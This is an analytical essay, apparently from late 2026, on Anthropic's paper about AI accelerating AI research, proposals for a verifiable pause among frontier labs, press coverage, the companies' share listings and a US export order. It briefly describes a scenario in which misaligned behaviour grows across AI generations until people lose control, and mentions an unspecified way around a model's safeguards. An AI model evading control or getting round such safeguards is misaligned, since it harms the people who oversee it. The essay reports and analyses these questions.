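Four days before OpenAI's essay appeared, Anthropic had taken up the question of how labs could trust each other to stop, in a paper called *When AI builds itself*. It came from the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, and was written by Marina Favaro, who leads the institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most of the paper is evidence that AI already speeds up AI development, including internal figures that Anthropic had not released before. The policy argument takes up the last five paragraphs. In them, Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and they listed what a pause would require. They did not ask anyone to stop immediately, though several news outlets reported that they had.

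### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Favaro and Clark started with public tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, and the time it took for task length to double had fallen from about seven months to about four. Anthropic expected that, if the trend held, models could manage tasks that take a person days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. These tests measure a model working alone, so Favaro and Clark used Anthropic's own records to examine how much faster a company's research goes when its staff use the model.

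By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent figure is, if anything, slightly low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators. People still set the goals and reviewed the code, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck.

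Each engineer was also merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic gave the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, but this probably matters little because output per engineer was flat until 2025. Lines of code measure quantity and not quality, which is a more important limitation. Favaro and Clark acknowledged this and called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

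Some of the extra code also went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to that job for four years, so counting the fixes as four years saved would be misleading.

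In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. The trial can't be used to estimate Anthropic's gain, because those developers used much weaker models and some had little experience with them, but it is a good reason not to rely on a poll to measure that gain.

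The speed test is better controlled. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

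The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Favaro and Clark warned against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Goldstein misunderstood the figure and wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster. Models should be compared on the same task, and by that measure the improvement in a year was very large. But the task's goal and scoring were fixed in advance, and much of the difficulty of research lies in deciding what to aim for.

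Anthropic had also given Claude more freedom in an experiment published in April, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of it in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

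To test judgement more directly, Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

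All 129 human choices had turned out badly, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of beating each one. Anthropic did not present the test as a like-for-like comparison, and Tom's Hardware gave it credit for that. To check the judge, the company repeated the test at 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong. The models won only about 20 per cent of the time in that test, a result Anthropic gives in a footnote.

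Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so averaging the two would not show how often Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's. The improvement between models is more informative, though it amounts to about 17 of 129 decisions, and Claude was the judge. Favaro and Clark called it an early signal, which seems about right.

### What eight times as much code is worth

A month later, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He wanted to estimate the "researcher uplift", the number U for which AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything U times faster. He treated research as having two inputs, code and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. The simplest economic model of this kind, known as Cobb-Douglas, is

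Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI multiplies the code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With M at 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

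That model fixes how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general model in which a parameter, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other, and the result hardly changed. With σ at 0.5, code is a poor substitute, so researchers would spend much less of their time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and U is 2.75. With σ at 2, they would spend most of their time coding and would need AI to make each hour only 4.8 times as productive, and U is 2.91.

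U barely changes with σ here only because M is 8, which happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. For values of σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M equals e². But AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowered U to between about 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

The calculation assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth about as much as one from before 2025, which is doubtful. In METR's trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa showed that a factor of 1.83, in the middle of that range, would cut the rise in code from 8 to 4.4 times and U to around 2. He doubted that more verbose code explained most of the rise, because output per person had jumped from 2.5 to 5.8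 times the baseline in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

His colleague Nate Rush was less convinced. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Rush also objected to concluding so much from a single metric this early.

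Other researchers have faced the same problem of counting work that people would not have done by hand. Epoch AI, a research group that studied the code repository of OpenAI's Codex, treated its estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) designed a survey to separate speed from value, defined as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. Anthropic's poll addressed part of the problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but respondents still had to guess how they would have managed without AI.

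Even a correct figure for how much faster researchers work would overstate how much faster AI improves, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa used a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is roughly the labour speed-up, raised to the power of 0.55, times the growth in compute, raised to the power of 0.45. With compute held constant, researchers working 2.83 times as fast would make AI progress about 1.77 times as fast. That may be compatible with Anthropic's April statement that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. By the same formula, the fourfold gain in the March poll would have more than doubled the company's pace, which is another reason to think the poll's figure is too high.

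Kwa did not find this reassuring. Researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive before the overall pace doubled, and he thought that would basically require AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding. The labs are also adding compute quickly, so progress could speed up a lot before AI's own contribution crossed the threshold.

### Whether faster coding leads to self-improvement

Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, accepted that Claude had become much better at writing code but thought Favaro and Clark had concluded too much from it. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he argued that they had frightened people about losing control of AI when they had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". He called this "to some degree" a bait and switch, and argued that AGI would need new ideas, not just better-optimised code. He also thought the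 argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration.

Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Marcus used it to mean a coding tool that is useful to people, and said the industry had already achieved it. Anthropic meant a system that designs and builds its own successor, and wrote "We are not there yet." They therefore agree fairly closely about what AI could do in June 2026, but disagree about whether the remaining human work, above all choosing which problems matter, will hold progress back.

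Favaro and Clark answered that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers build something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at most of that work. So even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work. This is a strong argument that progress will speed up, but a weaker one that AI will take over the whole process, because a company that automates the small steps may just need the next big idea sooner and have to wait for it.

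Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, which it thought unlikely, progress levels off because adding more compute and data does not produce judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which it considered the most probable on current evidence, AI does most of the development while people still set the direction and check the results. The slowest remaining step, such as human review, then limits the overall pace.

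In the third future, AI systems build their successors, and compute largely determines how fast they improve. Favaro and Clark were least certain what would happen to alignment in that case. AI might discover solutions that people had missed or, if it found none, be wise enough to halt development itself. Alternatively, the occasional misaligned behaviour of today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control.

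Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted critics, most of whom did not dispute the numbers. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought AI writing more code made it a helpful technology and not "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a recursive self-improvement "hype train". *RSI Is the New AGI* quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in the paper along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". These are reasonable warnings about the forecast. They are less persuasive against the claim that AI was already changing how labs work, since OpenAI's September figures also showed agents doing a large amount of research labour, though people still stepped in often.

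None of Anthropic's internal figures separates the gains from using AI from those due to more compute, better data and its own researchers' ideas. The paper is good evidence that AI speeds up programming and well-defined experiments, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could manage without people. The case for preparing a pause does not depend on settling that question. If it takes years to build a way to check that every lab has stopped, governments and companies would have to start before they knew whether they would need it.

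### The conditions for a pause

Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI to allow more time to deal with its implications would probably be good if it could be done effectively. They worried that a slowdown might only let the least cautious developers catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. One lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought that would accomplish much less, because another lab would take the lead and the world would still lack a wider process for deciding what to do.

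Anthropic had already applied similar reasoning to itself. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train any model until it could be certain that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The June paper is slightly more favourable to pausing alone, but it still makes Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

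Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator whom Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, suggested that the leading lab could, by itself, stop using its best model for frontier research while everyone else had access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would, by definition, stay where it was, and that the lab would not gain a dangerous amount of power over the others. He offered the idea as a test for companies that said they wanted to slow self-improvement, though he did not want to slow it himself.

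The proposal addresses Anthropic's point about handing over the lead better than an ordinary pause does, because the leading lab could keep selling its model and doing other work. But the frontier would stop advancing only until another lab used that model to build a better one. That lab would then have to accept the same restriction, as would each lab that overtook it. The labs would therefore still need an agreement and a way to check what each did privately with its best model.

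Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Most of this was missing from the 2023 pause letter. An agreed end condition would answer Altman's question about what should happen after a six-month pause. The labs would need an adjudicator if one accused another of cheating.

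Favaro and Clark thought even detection, a lower standard than verification, would be much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many ordinary uses, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. They took some encouragement from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But they noted that such regimes took decades to build, and said there was not that much time.

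Opinions differed on whether any of this could happen. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible", and that even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, cited by Outlook Business, found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all moved towards stronger review of models. But accepting outside review is a much smaller concession for companies than stopping work. Clark told CNN that rival countries had found ways to stabilise parts of the nuclear arms race at the height of the Cold War. That comparison is closer, but those governments controlled the missiles themselves, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI.

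It is also unclear which countries would have to take part. Goldstein pointed out that the paper does not contain the word "China", although he thought a global pause could not be achieved without Beijing. Favaro and Clark required labs in more than one country, but they did not say how close to the frontier a lab had to be. Nolan presumed they meant OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, all American companies. If Chinese labs count as near the frontier, the agreement probably needs both the American and Chinese governments. If they do not, a Chinese lab could catch up while the American labs were stopped, which is the outcome Anthropic most wanted to avoid.

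Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed for verifying a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expect" is weaker than a firm commitment, and the verification systems had not yet been built. Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, thought Anthropic was describing an option it did not plan to take.

Such a promise can still be useful. If every leading lab made it sincerely, and all of them could check on each other, they could stop together without anyone having to go first. Hassabis had taken a similar position in January. But if nobody builds the means of checking, every lab can keep the promise without ever slowing down. Anthropic partly addressed this by offering to help build those means. The institute would research verification with others. It would also hold discussions over the following months with policymakers,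 researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, and publish what came out of them. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company also planned to take the subject to lawmakers.

### The two proposals compared

The two companies had almost the same aims but differed in almost everything they said about how to achieve them. Anthropic wanted an option to slow or pause AI development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, and Altman and Pachocki wanted coordinated action to help resilience, safety and alignment keep pace.

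| | Anthropic, 4 June | Altman and Pachocki, 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show that AI is speeding up AI development, and to argue for an option to slow or pause it | To set out OpenAI's plans for spreading the benefits of AI, with one paragraph on coordination |
| Evidence | Public benchmarks and internal data on code, experiments and research decisions | No data; an "internal belief" about AI's share of research in March 2028 |
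| Trigger | Needed, but left open, as is the condition for ending a pause | "When needed" |
| Who acts | Several labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | "The world" |
| Institution | None named, though someone must adjudicate | An international organisation, with no stated members or legal powers |
| Verification | Essential; methods still to be developed | Not mentioned |
| Own commitment | Expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so | None |
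| Promised next steps | Research on verification, discussions with outsiders and published results | None for the organisation |

The main difference is that OpenAI named an institution but said very little about the conditions under which it would act, while Anthropic described the conditions without naming an institution. OpenAI's organisation could serve as the adjudicator in Anthropic's framework, settling disputes under the framework's rules.

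Some of the hardest parts would still be missing, including the trigger. An obvious candidate is the threshold Anthropic already uses, which is met when AI doubles the overall pace of the company's AI progress. But Anthropic had not published how it measures this, and Kwa and his colleague, working from the same published figure, could not agree on how productive its researchers had become. An international body would have to measure this at every lab, including labs that would prefer to stay below the threshold.

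The companies also differed over what they wanted to be able to do. Anthropic wrote about both slowing and pausing, but its conditions are mostly about labs that have stopped, which is easier to verify than a slowdown. OpenAI mentioned only slowing and did not discuss verification.

There are reasonable arguments both for creating an organisation first and for settling the conditions first. A permanent organisation can revise its rules as the technology changes, which Altman had stressed in New Delhi, and it gives governments somewhere to negotiate. But governments could spend years setting one up and still disagree about when it should act. Settling the conditions first would let labs and governments know what they were agreeing to, and research on verification can begin before any treaty exists. The risk is that each lab waits for the others and nobody has the authority to bring them together.

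Anthropic's approach was the more useful of the two in June 2026, mainly because it identified problems that people could start working on. OpenAI was clearer that slowing frontier AI is a matter for the world and not only for the labs. Anthropic wanted people outside the companies to join the discussion, but in the pause it described, the labs make the agreement and check on each other.

### Press reports of a pause

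Many readers learned of the Anthropic paper through headlines that presented it as a demand to stop AI development. Fortune's headline said the company was urging "a global pause on development", although Nolan wrote in the article that Anthropic wanted one only if several labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. ABC7's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026) put the words "global freeze" above a CNN report. In that report, Clark compared AI development to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option".

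TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026), an AFP story, also quoted the sentence about having an option. It added that an agreement would need the United States and China in particular, which is a sensible inference but is not in the paper. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) went further and said Anthropic had called on the world's major labs to slow or temporarily pause. It also said the company had warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years. Goldstein gave a similar date, but Favaro and Clark gave none.

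Quartz more carefully reported that Anthropic had called for a mechanism but not for an immediate unilateral pause. Gizmodo wrongly reported that Anthropic had said "unilaterally tapping the brakes" would probably be a good thing, when the company had argued that a lab acting alone would achieve little.

ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had called for a pause. ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, took Anthropic's vague language as a sign that companies will not lead a slowdown. Its reading of the two texts is accurate, whether or not one accepts that conclusion. Altman and Pachocki described a slowdown that would come through an organisation that did not yet exist.

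The reporting also obscured how the two proposals differed on institutions. In July, SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed an international AI watchdog. OpenAI had at least proposed an international organisation. In Anthropic's June paper, Favaro and Clark did not propose one. They noted that the world lacked a "global coordination mechanism" but left open what form it should take.

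## Share filings and model releases in June 2026

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published its paper, and OpenAI announced its own filing on the day Altman and Pachocki's essay appeared. The next day Anthropic released its most capable models. Several critics concluded that Anthropic's talk of slowing down was meant for investors or regulators. The dates give some reason for suspicion, but the companies' actions later in the year are better evidence of their motives.

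### The order of events

The two filings and Anthropic's release all came between 1 and 9 June. OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6, came later. Noles (2026) found in *GPT-5.6 Rumors* that OpenAI's documentation still listed GPT-5.5 as the flagship on 22 June, though some accounts place GPT-5.6's release in the same fortnight as the filings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces a confidential filing, days after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion |
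| 4 June | Anthropic publishes "When AI builds itself" |
| 8 June | OpenAI publishes Altman and Pachocki's essay and announces its own confidential filing; its latest valuation is $852 billion |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
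| 26 June | The department lets a small group use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

Both valuations come from private funding rounds. OpenAI's figure dates from March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic's is about 13 per cent higher, though also two months more recent. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, noted that Anthropic might now go public before OpenAI.

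OpenAI said on 8 June that it had "recently" submitted its IPO paperwork, so the filing may have come some days earlier. The announcement coincided with the essay, and OpenAI chose the date of both. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* linked the two, describing the essay as partly an account of how OpenAI would use any capital it raised.

### What a confidential S-1 commits a company to

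A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called an S-1. If it files confidentially, it submits a draft, and the SEC reviews its finances before prospective investors can see them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company can still withdraw after filing. Anthropic (2026) said its filing gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and any sale would depend on market conditions.

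OpenAI was even vaguer, saying it had not decided on timing. It thought a listing might take a while because some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), it gave one reason for announcing the filing: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it."

A draft filing is useful even to a company in no hurry to go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Axios (*OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*) that if Anthropic published its details first, OpenAI could study them and adjust its own. Still, OpenAI seems to have been seriously preparing to list. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported that it was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as early as the autumn.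 Two days after the announcement, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that Altman had told employees to expect the IPO within the next year.

So neither company was selling shares to the public when it wrote about slowing down AI, but both expected to need a lot of outside money. OpenAI had told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and future shareholders were bound to read what it published in June.

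### How the listings stood by December 2026

Anthropic went ahead with its listing and filed publicly in late October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026) reported operating income of $974 million for the second quarter. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion before its shares began trading on 19 November. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion. The shares closed at $97 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

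OpenAI stayed private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that it expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the IPO was expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

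### The Commerce Department order

Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public. In April the company had judged such models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses, and had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic now had safeguards that blocked requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and usually passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in these safeguards.

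On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might let people use the model to find flaws in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It also argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government objected to. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal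 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out.

Two weeks later, the department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group that included cyber defenders, but a letter seen by reporters left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that customers had been without Fable 5 for 18 days.

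The episode is relevant to both proposals because it showed that a government could take a frontier model out of use in a day. However, the order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It also had almost none of the features that Favaro and Clark had wanted in an agreement. Nobody outside the government and the company knew exactly what had triggered the order or what would end it, and no neutral party could settle the dispute. Customers in other countries lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in, which is a reasonable argument for making such decisions internationally.

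OpenAI's release two weeks later went more smoothly, partly because the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company made GPT-5.6 generally available 13 days after the preview began.

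OpenAI objected to this short delay just after asking for a way to slow frontier AI. The two positions are compatible, since the essay was about development and officials had improvised a restriction on deployment. But the objection suggests that OpenAI, though it supported restraint in principle, was much less willing to accept it from its own government in June 2026.

The two companies' models also performed very similarly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new series, scored 88.8 per cent and Mythos 5 88 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI charged $5 for a million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) of input and $30 for a million of output, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50. Either company would probably have lost customers to the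 other quite quickly if it had held back alone that month.

### The charge that the calls were self-interested

Critics made several accusations, nearly all about Anthropic's paper and not OpenAI's essay. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who thought a pause impossible, also doubted that Anthropic was sincere. He told Scientific American that he had read the blog posts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." The magazine added that sceptics could see such warnings as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic continues to race towards it.

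Researchers at Fudan University focused on the listing, arguing that safety was Anthropic's main way of standing out from competitors and that reinforcing that reputation just before selling shares made commercial sense. They also noted that the figures Anthropic used to show danger would work equally well to show investors how advanced its technology was. That is a fair point, given how much of the paper was about what Claude could do.

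They were less persuasive when they contrasted the paper with Amodei not signing the 2023 pause letter. Models were much weaker then, and a person could consistently reject an immediate pause in 2023 and support having the option of one three years later.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thought Anthropic wanted control over regulation. In his view, the company compared frontier AI to nuclear weapons, while continuing to build it, so that the government would protect the company's position. He thought the real targets were cheaper open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market or to slow its competitors while it regrouped.

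Altman had made a similar accusation before the June paper, when he called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and likened it to playing up a danger and then selling protection against it. A few days after the paper appeared, he and Pachocki signed a proposal with much the same aim. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have objected mainly to a competitor getting the credit for warning about it.

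Some of these accusations are hard to combine. If a pause is impossible, as Giansiracusa believed, Anthropic could not expect one to protect it from competition, and the paper would be useful only as publicity. Sacks's accusation makes sense only if the company thought governments might act. The same executives could want publicity among investors and regulators' protection from competition, but a critic who accuses them of both has to explain why they expected the proposal to succeed with one audience and be harmless with the other.

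Sacks's claim about open-source models also depends on who would have to pause. In June the Chinese company Z.ai was attracting attention with GLM-5.2, an openly available model that was good at programming. A pause limited to the few leading labs would have given such models time to catch up instead of suppressing them, whereas one that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would have held them back. Anthropic had not said which kind it wanted.

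### The replies

The simplest defence is that the idea predates the filings. OpenAI's founders suggested limiting the growth of frontier capability in May 2023, and Amodei discussed a slower pace at Davos in January 2026. In early May, Clark put the probability of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. These dates make it unlikely that either company invented the idea for a share sale.

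The companies' earlier statements do not explain why both returned to the subject in the same week. Companies prepare for a listing well before they file, so they may already have had investors in mind when they made statements in May. The earlier statements are a better defence of OpenAI than of Anthropic, because OpenAI's go back three years, though with long gaps.

A second reply is that a slowdown would hurt a company selling shares. Investors were paying for fast growth, and a company that had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would struggle to pay for them if its models stopped improving. Suggesting that governments might need to hold the company back would be a strange way to attract those investors.

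This reply would be strong if investors thought a slowdown likely. The expected loss from asking for one is roughly the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that the request brings it about. Both companies had attached conditions that nobody could meet in 2026, so investors could reasonably treat that chance as close to zero. A worldwide slowdown might also do less harm to the leading labs than to companies trying to overtake them. The reply therefore shows that the proposals were an odd way to attract investors, but not that they carried a large expected loss.

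The best reply is that both texts describe competition as the problem. Altman and Pachocki had called competitive incentives hard to escape. Anthropic wrote that under a pause "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Goldstein, who quoted that passage in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, took the warning as sincere and thought the company had, if anything, understated the danger. If each lab would like everyone to slow down but loses by going first, a sincere lab will call for an agreement and still release its next model. Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after its paper, as one would expect of a company in that position.

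But it is also what a company with no intention of slowing down would do. Because the defence excuses any behaviour in the absence of an agreement, releases alone cannot show whether the company is sincere. A better test is whether it does things that a sincere company would be much more likely to do than an insincere one, usually because the company would lose more by them than it could gain in publicity or influence.

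### Which later acts help to tell the explanations apart

If the calls were mainly for investors, the companies would probably have toned them down as the share sale approached and the lawyers grew more cautious, and stopped making them when they threatened to cost money. If the calls were an attempt to control regulation, the companies would probably have asked for rules that burdened competitors more than themselves. If the calls were sincere, the companies would probably have made some sacrifices without waiting for everyone else, and continued the calls after the listing.

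Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 looks at first like a large sacrifice. On 11 September he told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". That week, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman was happy to delay for the sake of safety. Altman also said that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

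But OpenAI already had other reasons to wait. On 8 June it said that a listing might take a while. On 25 June The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen quickly. Four days later, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. The weak response from private investors that autumn suggests that a share sale in 2026 might have gone badly. OpenAI would probably have delayed even without the worry about safety, so the delay is very little evidence of that worry.

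Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid, but wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss a frightening future than present problems. She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a chance to sell. Because they are impatient, the delay hurts Altman somewhat, but a failed listing would have hurt him more.

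On 12 September, about six weeks before Anthropic's public filing, Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and promised independent evaluators permanent access inside the company, on the same level as employees. This promise is harder to explain as investor relations, because a company concerned only with its share price would have little reason to invite outsiders who might find something embarrassing just before the sale. Unlike the promise in the June paper, it also did not depend on what other labs did. It is the best evidence from these months that Anthropic wanted more than publicity. Its value still depends on what the evaluators see and whether they can publish it, and giving them access does not slow AI development.

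Investors in the share sale paid a record sum for Anthropic just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that progress must slow, so they evidently did not expect a slowdown to harm the company much. Amodei could not have been sure of that in September, and he took some risk in calling for a slowdown. But future calls for one, from Anthropic or anyone else, will be weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies now know that investors tolerate them.

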